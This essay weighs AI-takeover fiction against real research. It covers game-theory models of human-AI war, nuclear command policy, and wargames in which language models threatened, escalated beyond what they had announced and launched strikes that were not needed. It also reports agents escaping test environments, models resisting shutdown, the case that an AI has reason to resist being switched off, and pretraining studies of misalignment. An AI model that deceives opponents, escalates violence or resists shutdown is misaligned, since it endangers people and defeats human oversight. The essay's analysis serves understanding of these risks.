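A month after *AI 2027* appeared, Christopher McQuarrie's film *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) returned to an AI that seizes nuclear weapons. The AI, called the Entity, has filled the world's networks with lies and is taking over the nuclear powers' arsenals one by one. It plans to destroy humanity in a nuclear war and survive in a protected data vault in South Africa. It can't get into the vault without help, so it shows the secret agent Ethan Hunt a vision of the coming war and demands that he let it in.

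By the reasoning above, the Entity would have done better to hire a burglar who knew nothing about it. Telling Hunt about the vault gives him leverage, and he uses it as bait. His team frightens the Entity into fleeing there and traps it in a small storage device within a fraction of a second. Meanwhile the American president's advisers want her to strike the other nuclear powers first, but she takes her own missiles offline. This weakness in the Entity's plan makes the film possible, because an audience can follow a countdown more easily than a gradual change in who advises the Pentagon.

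Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, which reached American cinemas in February 2026, has both the countdown and the gradual change. A man from a ruined future walks into a diner in Los Angeles and recruits the customers to stop a rogue AI that same night. One recruit is Ingrid, whose boyfriend left her for a virtual world. Before the man can fight the AI, he has to convince people who are looking at their phones that anything is wrong.

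### Goldstein's case for a war that both sides could avoid

All these machines are either far stronger than people or able to hide until they are. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein, of the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's bargaining model to AIs of roughly human ability that have their own aims and act together. He leaves out vastly stronger machines, and compares a conflict with one of those to people stepping on an anthill. The winner would lose so little that the two sides would have almost nothing to bargain over.

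In his version of the model, war destroys a fixed share of the prize. Suppose that share is a fifth and each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize from a war, and no division can give both of them that much.

Goldstein thinks people and AIs are especially likely to disagree in this way. They would have no earlier wars to learn from, and tests of AI ability don't predict well who would win a battle. The two sides might also reason so differently that they would draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Many people may assume that an AI can only be an obedient tool, so they would put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent, and an AI would find it hard to negotiate with them.

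The commitment problem would be worse than usual too, because AIs can become more capable quickly and without warning. Goldstein notes that rivals can sometimes keep the peace through a gradual change in power by adjusting their bargain, but sudden jumps leave no time for this. Some of the most likely disputes would also be hard to settle by compromise, because they would be about power itself. An AI allowed to make half of the improvements it wants to make to itself would still be stronger in the next negotiation, and one that agreed to an off switch would be at people's mercy.

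Even after a war began, people and AIs might both want to keep it limited. Goldstein describes their choice as a game. The first number in each box is what people get, and the second is what the AIs get.

| | AIs fight a total war | AIs limit the war |
|---|---|---|
| **People fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **People limit the war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back alone does worst, so with these payoffs each should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human armies have often held back without talking, by stopping at a line both could see, such as a coast, or by not using nuclear weapons. Schelling called such lines *focal points*. AIs may have no cities, civilians or coast, so neither side could spare the other's in return for the same treatment.

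To address these problems, Goldstein would measure AI abilities more carefully, slow their growth, and build AIs that think more as people do. He also suggests giving AIs some territory and a vote, or even a democratic state of their own. Territory would give AIs something that people could refrain from attacking. Slowing the growth of AI would probably help more, but it would be harder to arrange, since each country and company would want the others to slow down first.

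### Peace through small contracts

Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, propose a different remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026). They start from the fact that the law treats an AI as its maker's property. If an AI shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals, and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to destroy it. Punishment can't deter such an AI, because it expects to be switched off anyway.

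This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. Salib and Goldstein want to change the game by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| What the two sides do | Without trade | With trade |
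|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 8 each |
| One attacks and the other does not | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, attacking gives a higher payoff whether the opponent is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or hostile (1 instead of 0). With trade, destroying a peaceful opponent brings 4, while trading with it brings 8. Each side should still attack if it is sure that the other will, but peace becomes the better choice once a side thinks the other is more than 20 per cent likely to keep the peace. If trade added 2 to each side's payoff instead of 5, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent.

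Salib and Goldstein do not think a promise between people and AIs not to destroy each other would work, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. People could withdraw a promise not to switch AIs off whenever they liked, and it would make AIs safer only by taking something away from people. Ordinary contracts are small enough for a court to enforce. For example, an AI might develop a cancer treatment in return for computing time, then make another deal the next week. After a few years both sides would have a great deal to lose by fighting, and the law could punish an AI by taking away some of what it had gained. In *Colossus*, Kuprin and his colleagues had no such contracts to protect them when the machines decided they were no longer useful.

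One objection is that people may soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI could gain by hiring people even if it did every job better. Suppose that in an hour it could either do research worth $1,000 or inspect ten bridges. Each inspection would then cost it $100 worth of research, so it would gain by paying a person anything less than $100 to do one, however slowly. Economists call this *comparative advantage*, but it protects people only while the AI's time is scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, each inspection would cost it 50 cents, and it would have no reason to pay a person more than that, which is too little to live on. Salib and Goldstein claim only that people will have something to offer for much longer than many expect.

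AIs might also use their earnings to become powerful enough to stop trading and take everything. Salib and Goldstein argue that where these rights make any difference, they are more likely to prevent a war than to cause one. That seems plausible for an AI that can't yet win, but one that expects to win easily next year has less reason to care about a court, and the rights would have helped make it rich.

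People might also break the peace first if trade was making the AIs too strong, as human governments do when they blockade Zero One in "The Second Renaissance". Goldstein's own account of shifting power predicts that reaction.

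## How the stories' assumptions compare with real AI

The contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose would work only with AIs that weigh costs and want something people can sell. The takeover stories also often assume that governments permanently hand over control of nuclear weapons, that machines make threats strategically, that they can seize infrastructure and run it without human labor, and that many machines act as one. Laws, experiments and product tests from the past two years bear on each of these assumptions.

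### Who can launch a nuclear weapon

*Colossus* depends on a president who gives a computer sole command of his country's missiles and leaves himself no way to take it back. No government is publicly known to have done this. The Soviet Union came closest in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, which the journalist David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, it would pass the power to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. Its designers had considered letting the system launch without the officers, but kept them.

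In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). This was the two countries' first such statement, Biden's national security adviser told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

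Congress followed a month later with Section 1638 of the annual defence act, which makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions about nuclear weapons. The text, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, sets no penalty for breaking this policy. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes stricter bills that three Democratic senators introduced between March and June 2026. Elissa Slotkin's bill would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to authorise a nuclear launch.

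The Trump administration repeated the American promise in May 2026, in a report for a conference on the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, so Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear powers that have not. Colossus has no human "in the loop", which the fact sheet defines as a person who must select and authorise a target before the weapon can attack it. It also has no human "on the loop", meaning a person who can step in to stop a weapon that otherwise attacks by itself.

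These promises are far from what Jones's president does, but they leave a lot open. The nuclear powers have not agreed how far AI may help with a nuclear decision, and the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among them about putting the principle into practice. A president with ten minutes to decide will depend on the people or software describing the situation. General Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has praised AI tools for sifting data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. If such tools were wrong, or had aims of their own, a human could still order a launch with little idea why. That danger is closer to the trusted adviser in *AI 2027* than to Colossus.

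The temptation that misled Jones's president also still exists. Recent experiments suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more believable when an automated system stands behind it, because fewer humans can back down. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says this finding has troubling implications.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Colossus also makes its threats much as Schelling would have advised. Kenneth Payne, who studies war at King's College London, tested how real language models behave when they can threaten each other. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

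Each model played the leader of one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. It played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it would do and separately chose what it actually did. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. A side won outright by gaining enough territory. Occasionally the program replaced a nuclear-level move with a more drastic one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

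At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. Most of the strikes were limited and aimed at military targets. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Hinted at nuclear use | Used a limited nuclear strike or went further | Reached the level of threatening cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
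| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times an accident escalated its action from a lower level. In one of those cases, it had just described its planned strikes as "strictly limited".

Eight of the 30 available actions involved some concession, from a symbolic gesture upwards. No model chose any of them or surrendered, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to send all forces back to where they had started, which happened 45 times. Threats didn't work very well, as the other side stepped down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

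The models used the language of strategy, writing about credibility, windows of opportunity and the uses of seeming unpredictable. Claude's small moves matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle of the range it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. Unlike Colossus, which continues to keep its word, Claude built a record of doing so and then took advantage of it.

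Payne's rules explain part of this. On each turn, the side that took the more drastic action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. Once either side had used a nuclear weapon, threats against cities counted for much more. The scenarios also included warnings to the models that backing down would make allies desert them or end their regime. The score did not account for the people living in the cities. A human player who wanted to win would have learned to escalate too, though perhaps not to refuse every concession while losing.

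Payne admits that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. All three models now have successors, and the results depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline except the one against itself, because its opponents came to predict that it would hold back. With a deadline, it won three quarters of its games, mostly by striking after they had stopped predicting an attack.

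A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more restraint. It put 151 situations to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. The model that most often recommended using a nuclear weapon, a version of Gemini, did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

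The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. A game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). That is still well short of 95 per cent, and his scoring probably explains some of the gap. A government might well get cautious advice if it consulted a model once, but it would have less reason to feel safe if it did so every hour through a long crisis.

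In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) removed the risk of retaliation by having nine models advise a nuclear-armed country against one with no nuclear weapons. The models were playing the last round of what the instructions called an academic game, and launching always won. In one version, the country was winning easily anyway, so a strike would kill people needlessly. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 of its English runs of that version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of its runs. Claude never launched when given the same instructions in Japanese.

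The language Claude reasoned in affected its decision more than the language of the question did. In a follow-up test where Claude had to write out its analysis, it launched the strike 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese, though the question was in English in both cases. When reasoning in Japanese, it brought up the moral harm of the strike, which the instructions had not mentioned. A strategist with settled aims would make the same decision in either language.

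Fictional machines usually have a fixed character, so people who study Colossus, for example, can learn what it will punish. A machine whose mercy depended on a deadline or on the wording of a request would be harder for defeated humans to deal with, but it might also be easier to influence if they discovered what wording worked.

### Breaking in and staying in

In Gwern Branwen's story, Clippy spreads to about a billion devices in a few days, which requires it to be extremely good at hacking. Real models have quickly improved at this. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model.

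Sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities were exaggerated. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos Preview was a real advance at exploiting flaws in programs, which means turning them into working attacks, but that it was less clear how much the model helped with finding flaws in practice.

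Britain's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. According to Quinn, a reporter for the technology site Digit, the model could move through vulnerable networks much faster than a person, but the institute could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and breaking into outside systems.

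The break-ins in the stories therefore look more realistic than they did even two years ago. But to seize infrastructure, a machine also has to stay in control while engineers disconnect cables, restore backups and run equipment by hand, and while other people use similar models to find and repair the flaws it exploited. Branwen's answer is that disconnecting the internet hurts people more than it hurts Clippy. This is a good answer because it relies on people's dependence on the network, not any special power of the machine.

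### Machines that still need hands

In *Reign of Steel*, the machines use automated factories and robot armies to replace the workers they are killing with a plague. Without those factories, the plague would have destroyed the machines too, since nobody would have been left to repair the power lines.

Some robots now work in real factories. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a trial that Google DeepMind announced in November and calls a pilot. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96 per cent of the time.

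This is one job, and engineers had given the model extra training for it. In the same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a broader test, in which nine general-purpose language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that it played a toy piano without trouble, but none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine. They put away a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. They struggled mostly with grasping objects.

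Whole jobs are harder still for AI models. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a test of 16 complete jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. In the first results, published on 28 November 2026, no model finished any of the jobs when controlling a simulated robot with a realistic body. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five when it could use free-floating grippers, and it completed 46 of 80 small tasks when the examiners split the jobs up.

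Small failures add up quickly over a long job. If a robot completes each step 57.5 per cent of the time (46 out of 80), it has about a 6 per cent chance of getting through five steps in a row. Even at 96 per cent, it would get through 20 steps less than half the time unless it could notice and correct its mistakes. The Mercedes robot could correct some of its mistakes, which may matter as much as its success rate.

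A machine that wiped out humanity in December 2026 would soon lose its electricity because, like Čapek's robots, it would have killed the people it depended on. Human labour gives people leverage for now, but that may not last. Astra surprised robotics specialists when it came out in September, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, though it had to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Part of that delay was easy to remove. In an experiment Laurente-Ticong describes, the researchers changed only the software between Astra and a pair of robot arms. The median time to stand three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the success rate rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten.

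### Copies on opposite sides

The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" can't be divided, because one system on a distant planet controls them all. Many other stories assume that machines will side with one another simply because they are machines. Payne's games between copies of the same model give some evidence against this. Claude playing Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one copy had beaten the other by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 spent 40 turns in a standoff without using nuclear weapons, but neither helped the other win.

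The copies fought because Payne had told them to lead rival countries. They could not talk in private and had no shared interest in the game. His result shows that a shared design does not by itself make two machines allies, but it leaves open what copies would do if they had their own aims and a private channel, as Colossus and Guardian do.

Copies of the same AI model don't always give the same advice. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, changing only the order of the possible answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed 43 per cent of the time. If many copies had to decide separately whether to accept a surrender, some would probably accept it and others would go on fighting.

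People could still face many machines that behave alike without coordinating. In Touchent's test, four models from four companies launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every version and every language. The lack of coordination would be little help to a country attacked by all four. It would make it easier to set the models against each other, as the humans in *Reign of Steel* do with their AIs, but only if the models had different goals.

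### What a plot needs

In "Existential Risks", a 2002 paper on ways humanity might die out, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what he called a *good-story bias*. People get their sense of what is realistic partly from novels and films, so they are likely to overestimate the chances of futures that make good stories. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it. That would be less fun to watch than a war in which heroes drive back an army of robots, but it might be much more likely.

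An example with invented numbers shows how strong the bias can be. Suppose only one AI takeover in ten would begin with an announcement, but writers are 20 times as likely to write about that kind as about the others. Announcements would then appear in 69 per cent of takeover stories (0.1 × 20 out of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9). Someone who judged by the stories would think an announcement likely, when it would actually be rare.

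The permanent handover of missiles to an AI seems to be the clearest example of an assumption made for the sake of the plot. It gives the story a single moment of defeat and a reason for a countdown. Real governments have promised to keep humans in control of these weapons. Giving the machines a single will is nearly as useful to the plot, because the hero then has one enemy to argue with. *Reign of Steel*, a roleplaying game setting, has 18 quarrelling machines, partly because its players need somewhere to hide.

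Assuming that machines can run without human labor also makes the writer's job easier. An AI that took over in 2026 would have to spend years paying, tricking or forcing technicians to keep the power on. Yudkowsky and Soares include those years in the Sable story, but most films leave them out. Strategic threats help the plot by giving the machine lines to speak, but they also have some basis in reality. Real models make such threats when cast as a national leader, though with less success than Colossus. Skill at hacking owes the least to plot, since hacking is dull to watch, and it has the strongest evidence of the five assumptions.

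Yudkowsky had already written about the problem in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". More than half the time he tried to talk about advanced AI, people responded by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They reasoned from these stories as if they were historical cases, though they didn't claim the stories were true. A fiction writer invents the events and has to settle every detail, whereas a careful forecaster would leave most details uncertain.

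The warning also applies to happy endings. In *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks humanity and John Connor leads the humans to victory, but the story is not evidence that people will have to fight a superintelligence or that they could beat one.

### Malice, competence and blunders

Films also need a villain, usually one who hates somebody. In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, Stephen Hawking said that the real risk from AI was competence, not malice. He compared people to ants whose anthill is flooded by a hydroelectric project, even though the person in charge doesn't hate ants. He argued that a very capable machine will achieve its goals, and that people are in trouble if those goals conflict with theirs, even if it doesn't hate them.

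Touchent's experiment gives a small example. Claude was already winning easily when it explained one of its launches by saying, "Launching eliminates all uncertainty and secures victory with zero risk." It expressed no hatred of the other country, unlike AM, which talks at length about its hatred of humans. Claude's instructions were to win and didn't mention the people who would die, and in that run Claude didn't mention them either.

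But Hawking's contrast omits the mistakes of a machine that is only fairly competent, which may be the greater danger with current AI. The models in Payne's games misread their opponents and made threats that backfired, and accidents twice led to all-out war. Few of the stories in this tradition have a machine that destroys people by mistake, perhaps because such a machine is a less compelling villain and the mistake would leave no victor to dictate terms.

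### What analysts can get from novelists

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are surely right that a story can't show how likely anything is, but it can show that something is possible or that an unexamined assumption might fail. Schelling, who helped organise crisis games for American officials, pointed out that no matter how rigorous a person is, he cannot list the things that would never occur to him. He was explaining the value of games in which other players supply the surprises, but a novelist can supply some too.

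Jones noticed in 1966 that precautions that keep an enemy out of a weapons system may also lock out its owners. Williamson saw in 1947 that a machine ordered to protect people might treat their objections as a symptom of illness. Neither idea depends on the story's setting, and an engineer could test either against a real design. Stories also follow the consequences further than a risk assessment usually does. An analyst might stop at listing "loss of control" as an outcome, but a novelist has to describe who cooks dinner the next day and which officials go back to work.

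The defence has limits, because writers copy one another. A century of fiction has featured many killer robots and relatively few biased AI advisers, though governments are much closer to using the advisers. Someone looking for overlooked dangers would learn more from one unusual story than from ten more stories about an AI like Skynet. Yudkowsky and Soares sensibly use the Sable story to help readers imagine the danger, and separate arguments to persuade them that it is real.

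## What the stories have done to audiences, policy and AI models

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that the Sable story will change how readers picture AI, while many researchers complain that films have already changed it for the worse. People repeat beliefs about these effects far more often than they test them. The evidence is a few surveys and experiments on audiences, one well-documented case of a film that led to a government policy, and some recent experiments on AI models, which learn to write partly from science fiction.

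### What people fear, and whether films taught them to

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the ideas in 300 fictional and nonfictional works about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming useless. They hope that AI will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will stop needing one another. They also hope that AI will give them power over others but fear that it will turn against them. Cave and Dihal call this last pair "dominance" and "uprising". *Colossus* contains both, since the government builds the machine to frighten its enemies and then cannot remove it. However, we cannot tell from the contents of these works how many people believe them.

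For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about the same eight ideas, in an online survey weighted to match the population. They worded the idea of an uprising as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." Forty-four per cent had come across this idea in the media or in conversation, 45 per cent were concerned about it and 7 per cent were excited. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true and 16 per cent thought it unlikely. Slightly more people were concerned about relying too much on machines (51 per cent) and about coming to prefer a machine's company to a human's (also 51 per cent).

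The survey's wording would cover Asimov's discreet Machines as well as Skynet, so it doesn't measure how many people fear a conquest. It is even weaker evidence of where the fear came from. When 622 of the respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*. That may understate the influence of films, because respondents were asked how they would explain AI to a friend, and people often forget where they picked up an idea.

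Experiments are better than surveys at separating cause from coincidence. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, published one in 2018 about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to their article on the politics website Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

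Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, but the films may not be the cause, because people who already distrust military robots may enjoy watching them go wrong. The reminder made the keenest viewers even more opposed. That is better evidence of the films' influence, but it applies only to a small group of fans.

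The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. With about 500 people in each half, a difference of less than six percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. Reading a list of titles is also a weak substitute for watching a film. The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues instead showed people a full-length film, either one with a humanoid robot in a main role or an unrelated one. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, and people with a clearer idea tended to feel closer to them. So a film about a robot can make people warmer towards robots, though a film about a robot army might not.

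Stories of conquest might affect people's politics more than their opinion of technology. Three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not lower their trust in politics. The experiments were not about AI, but John Connor's war against Skynet could plausibly have the same effect because it has a typical dystopian plot, in which people can remove an illegitimate ruler only by force.

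In a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026, which Our World in Data included in a comparison of surveys that November, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This cannot show that fiction caused their fear, because the people in the poll had grown up with *The Terminator* but had also read news about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. Even a poll with questions about films could not show it, because worried people may seek out worrying films. The podcasters who found *Colossus* convincing in 2026, for instance, had chosen to make a series about thinking machines. A better test would randomly assign people to watch *Colossus* or a film on another subject, then ask for their views of AI several months later.

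### The film that President Reagan couldn't forget

The best evidence that a film about a dangerous computer changed policy comes from *WarGames*. In the film, a teenager looking for new games dials into the main computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in the first chapter of *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war. At a meeting about missiles the next Wednesday, Reagan told the whole plot to his advisers and sixteen members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether someone could really break into its most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

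After fifteen months of studies and meetings, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It required agencies to secure every system that handled classified information, and to protect other sensitive data in proportion to the harm its loss might do. It also made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for securing the government's systems and required the government to help private companies protect theirs.

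The NSA's job was to intercept foreign communications, and the law barred it from spying on Americans. Civil libertarians in Congress thought the directive gave the agency too much power at home. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, sponsored a law that overrode it (Kaplan, 2016). Presidents then paid little attention to the subject for about a dozen years.

The link between film and policy is unusually clear here, because witnesses heard Reagan ask the question and officials began work on it at once. The film prompted him to ask about a problem that experts had known about for years. The engineer Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network. When the screenwriters doubted that a military computer would accept outside calls, Ware told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. The new directive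 replaced an earlier one on protecting communications. Vessey could answer so quickly because people in the Pentagon already knew the answer.

*WarGames* has a second danger, closer to the one in *Colossus*. The Air Force has replaced its missile launch crews with a computer that can't distinguish a game from a war. Reagan's question and the directive were both about the boy's break-in. The directive tells agencies how to keep intruders out of a computer but sets no limit on what they may let the computer control. The American policy on keeping people in charge of nuclear launches came forty years later.

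### Is *The Terminator* a useful warning?

Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told Hilden (*How new science fiction could help us improve AI*) that when they began to talk about the risks of AI, every article about the institute's work seemed to feature the Terminator. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told BBC News (*Why Terminator*) that the films did not match how anyone built AI systems or would build them in the foreseeable future. He thought superintelligence was very far away and was more concerned about governments using AI for surveillance and war. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen."

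Bengio has since changed his mind about the danger, though not necessarily about the films. According to GZERO Media, he now believes that unrestrained AI could threaten humanity's existence. He told Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, that in many experiments AI models do bad things to avoid being shut down, as Skynet does. His complaint that the films show the wrong kind of machine still holds, because a language model is very unlike an armed cyborg.

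In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug defends comparing the danger of AI to *The Terminator*. People who warn about AI fear that it may become more powerful than humans and not share their goals, and the film rests on the same two ideas. Yudkowsky and the journalist Kelsey Piper have both dismissed the film as a story about machines that hate people, but Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat. Skluug also thinks the denials backfire, because an expert who says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity will leave listeners confused or suspicious.

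The columnist Matthew Yglesias, whose interview with Piper prompted the essay, sided with skluug in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls the Hollywood picture of rebel robots "completely misleading" in Noema's *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, but thinks it did "a huge service" by getting people to think about AI early. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang rejects the idea of a machine that turns on people. He told Stone that those who expect it assume AI will share the values of Silicon Valley founders, who put growth above everything else.

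Neither the critics nor the defenders offer much evidence about audiences. Skluug's best example is asteroid tracking. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win political support for it. But astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter a few years earlier, and that also helped.

*The Terminator* gives a plausible reason why a machine might attack, but a misleading picture of how it would do it. Viewers can learn something useful from the reason, but good-story bias makes the robots easier to remember, and viewers who remember the robots instead may look for danger in the wrong place. A quarter of British respondents described AI in terms of robots, which suggests that this is a real risk, though they could have got the idea from other sources, such as toys.

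### How a story could teach a machine

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes film plots, fans' arguments about Skynet and essays on AI risk. In the process, it learns what different kinds of character usually do. Its makers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. If someone later tells it that it is an AI and that its operators mean to switch it off, it may resist, as the AIs in those texts would. This would not require fear. Clippy goes wrong in the same way in Gwern Branwen's story.

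Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout (2025), argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that both serious writing and fiction about misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims or habits its makers did not want, may help to produce it. A model that learns to predict a blog post about why powerful AIs will have bad goals may become more likely to adopt them, so people who warn about AI could be making it worse. Turner proposed that researchers measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on small ones, and that companies then apply the best remedies widely. He did not regard this as proved, and told Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that it was still "pretty hypothetical".

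The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also suspects that some misbehaving models are imitating characters from their training data. She asked Stone what difference that would make to the people affected. One difference is that a company may be able to train its model on stories with better characters to imitate.

### Training models on good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of Turner's idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is small by current standards.

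Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including passages about villains such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AIs facing a serious decision. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imaginary situations. One question, based on *AI 2027*, asked whether the model would design its successor to follow its developers' goals or to preserve its own. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before the models were trained as assistants.

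| What the model read | Situations like those in the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI made the models choose worse, as Turner had feared. But extra examples of bad behaviour had a small effect, and only in situations like those in the documents, while examples of good behaviour had a very large effect in all situations. Most of the benefit remained after all the models had received the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about good AIs.

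After the assistant training, the model with the extra bad examples unexpectedly made bad choices less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, a company that removed every hostile machine from its training text could end up with a model that was harder to correct.

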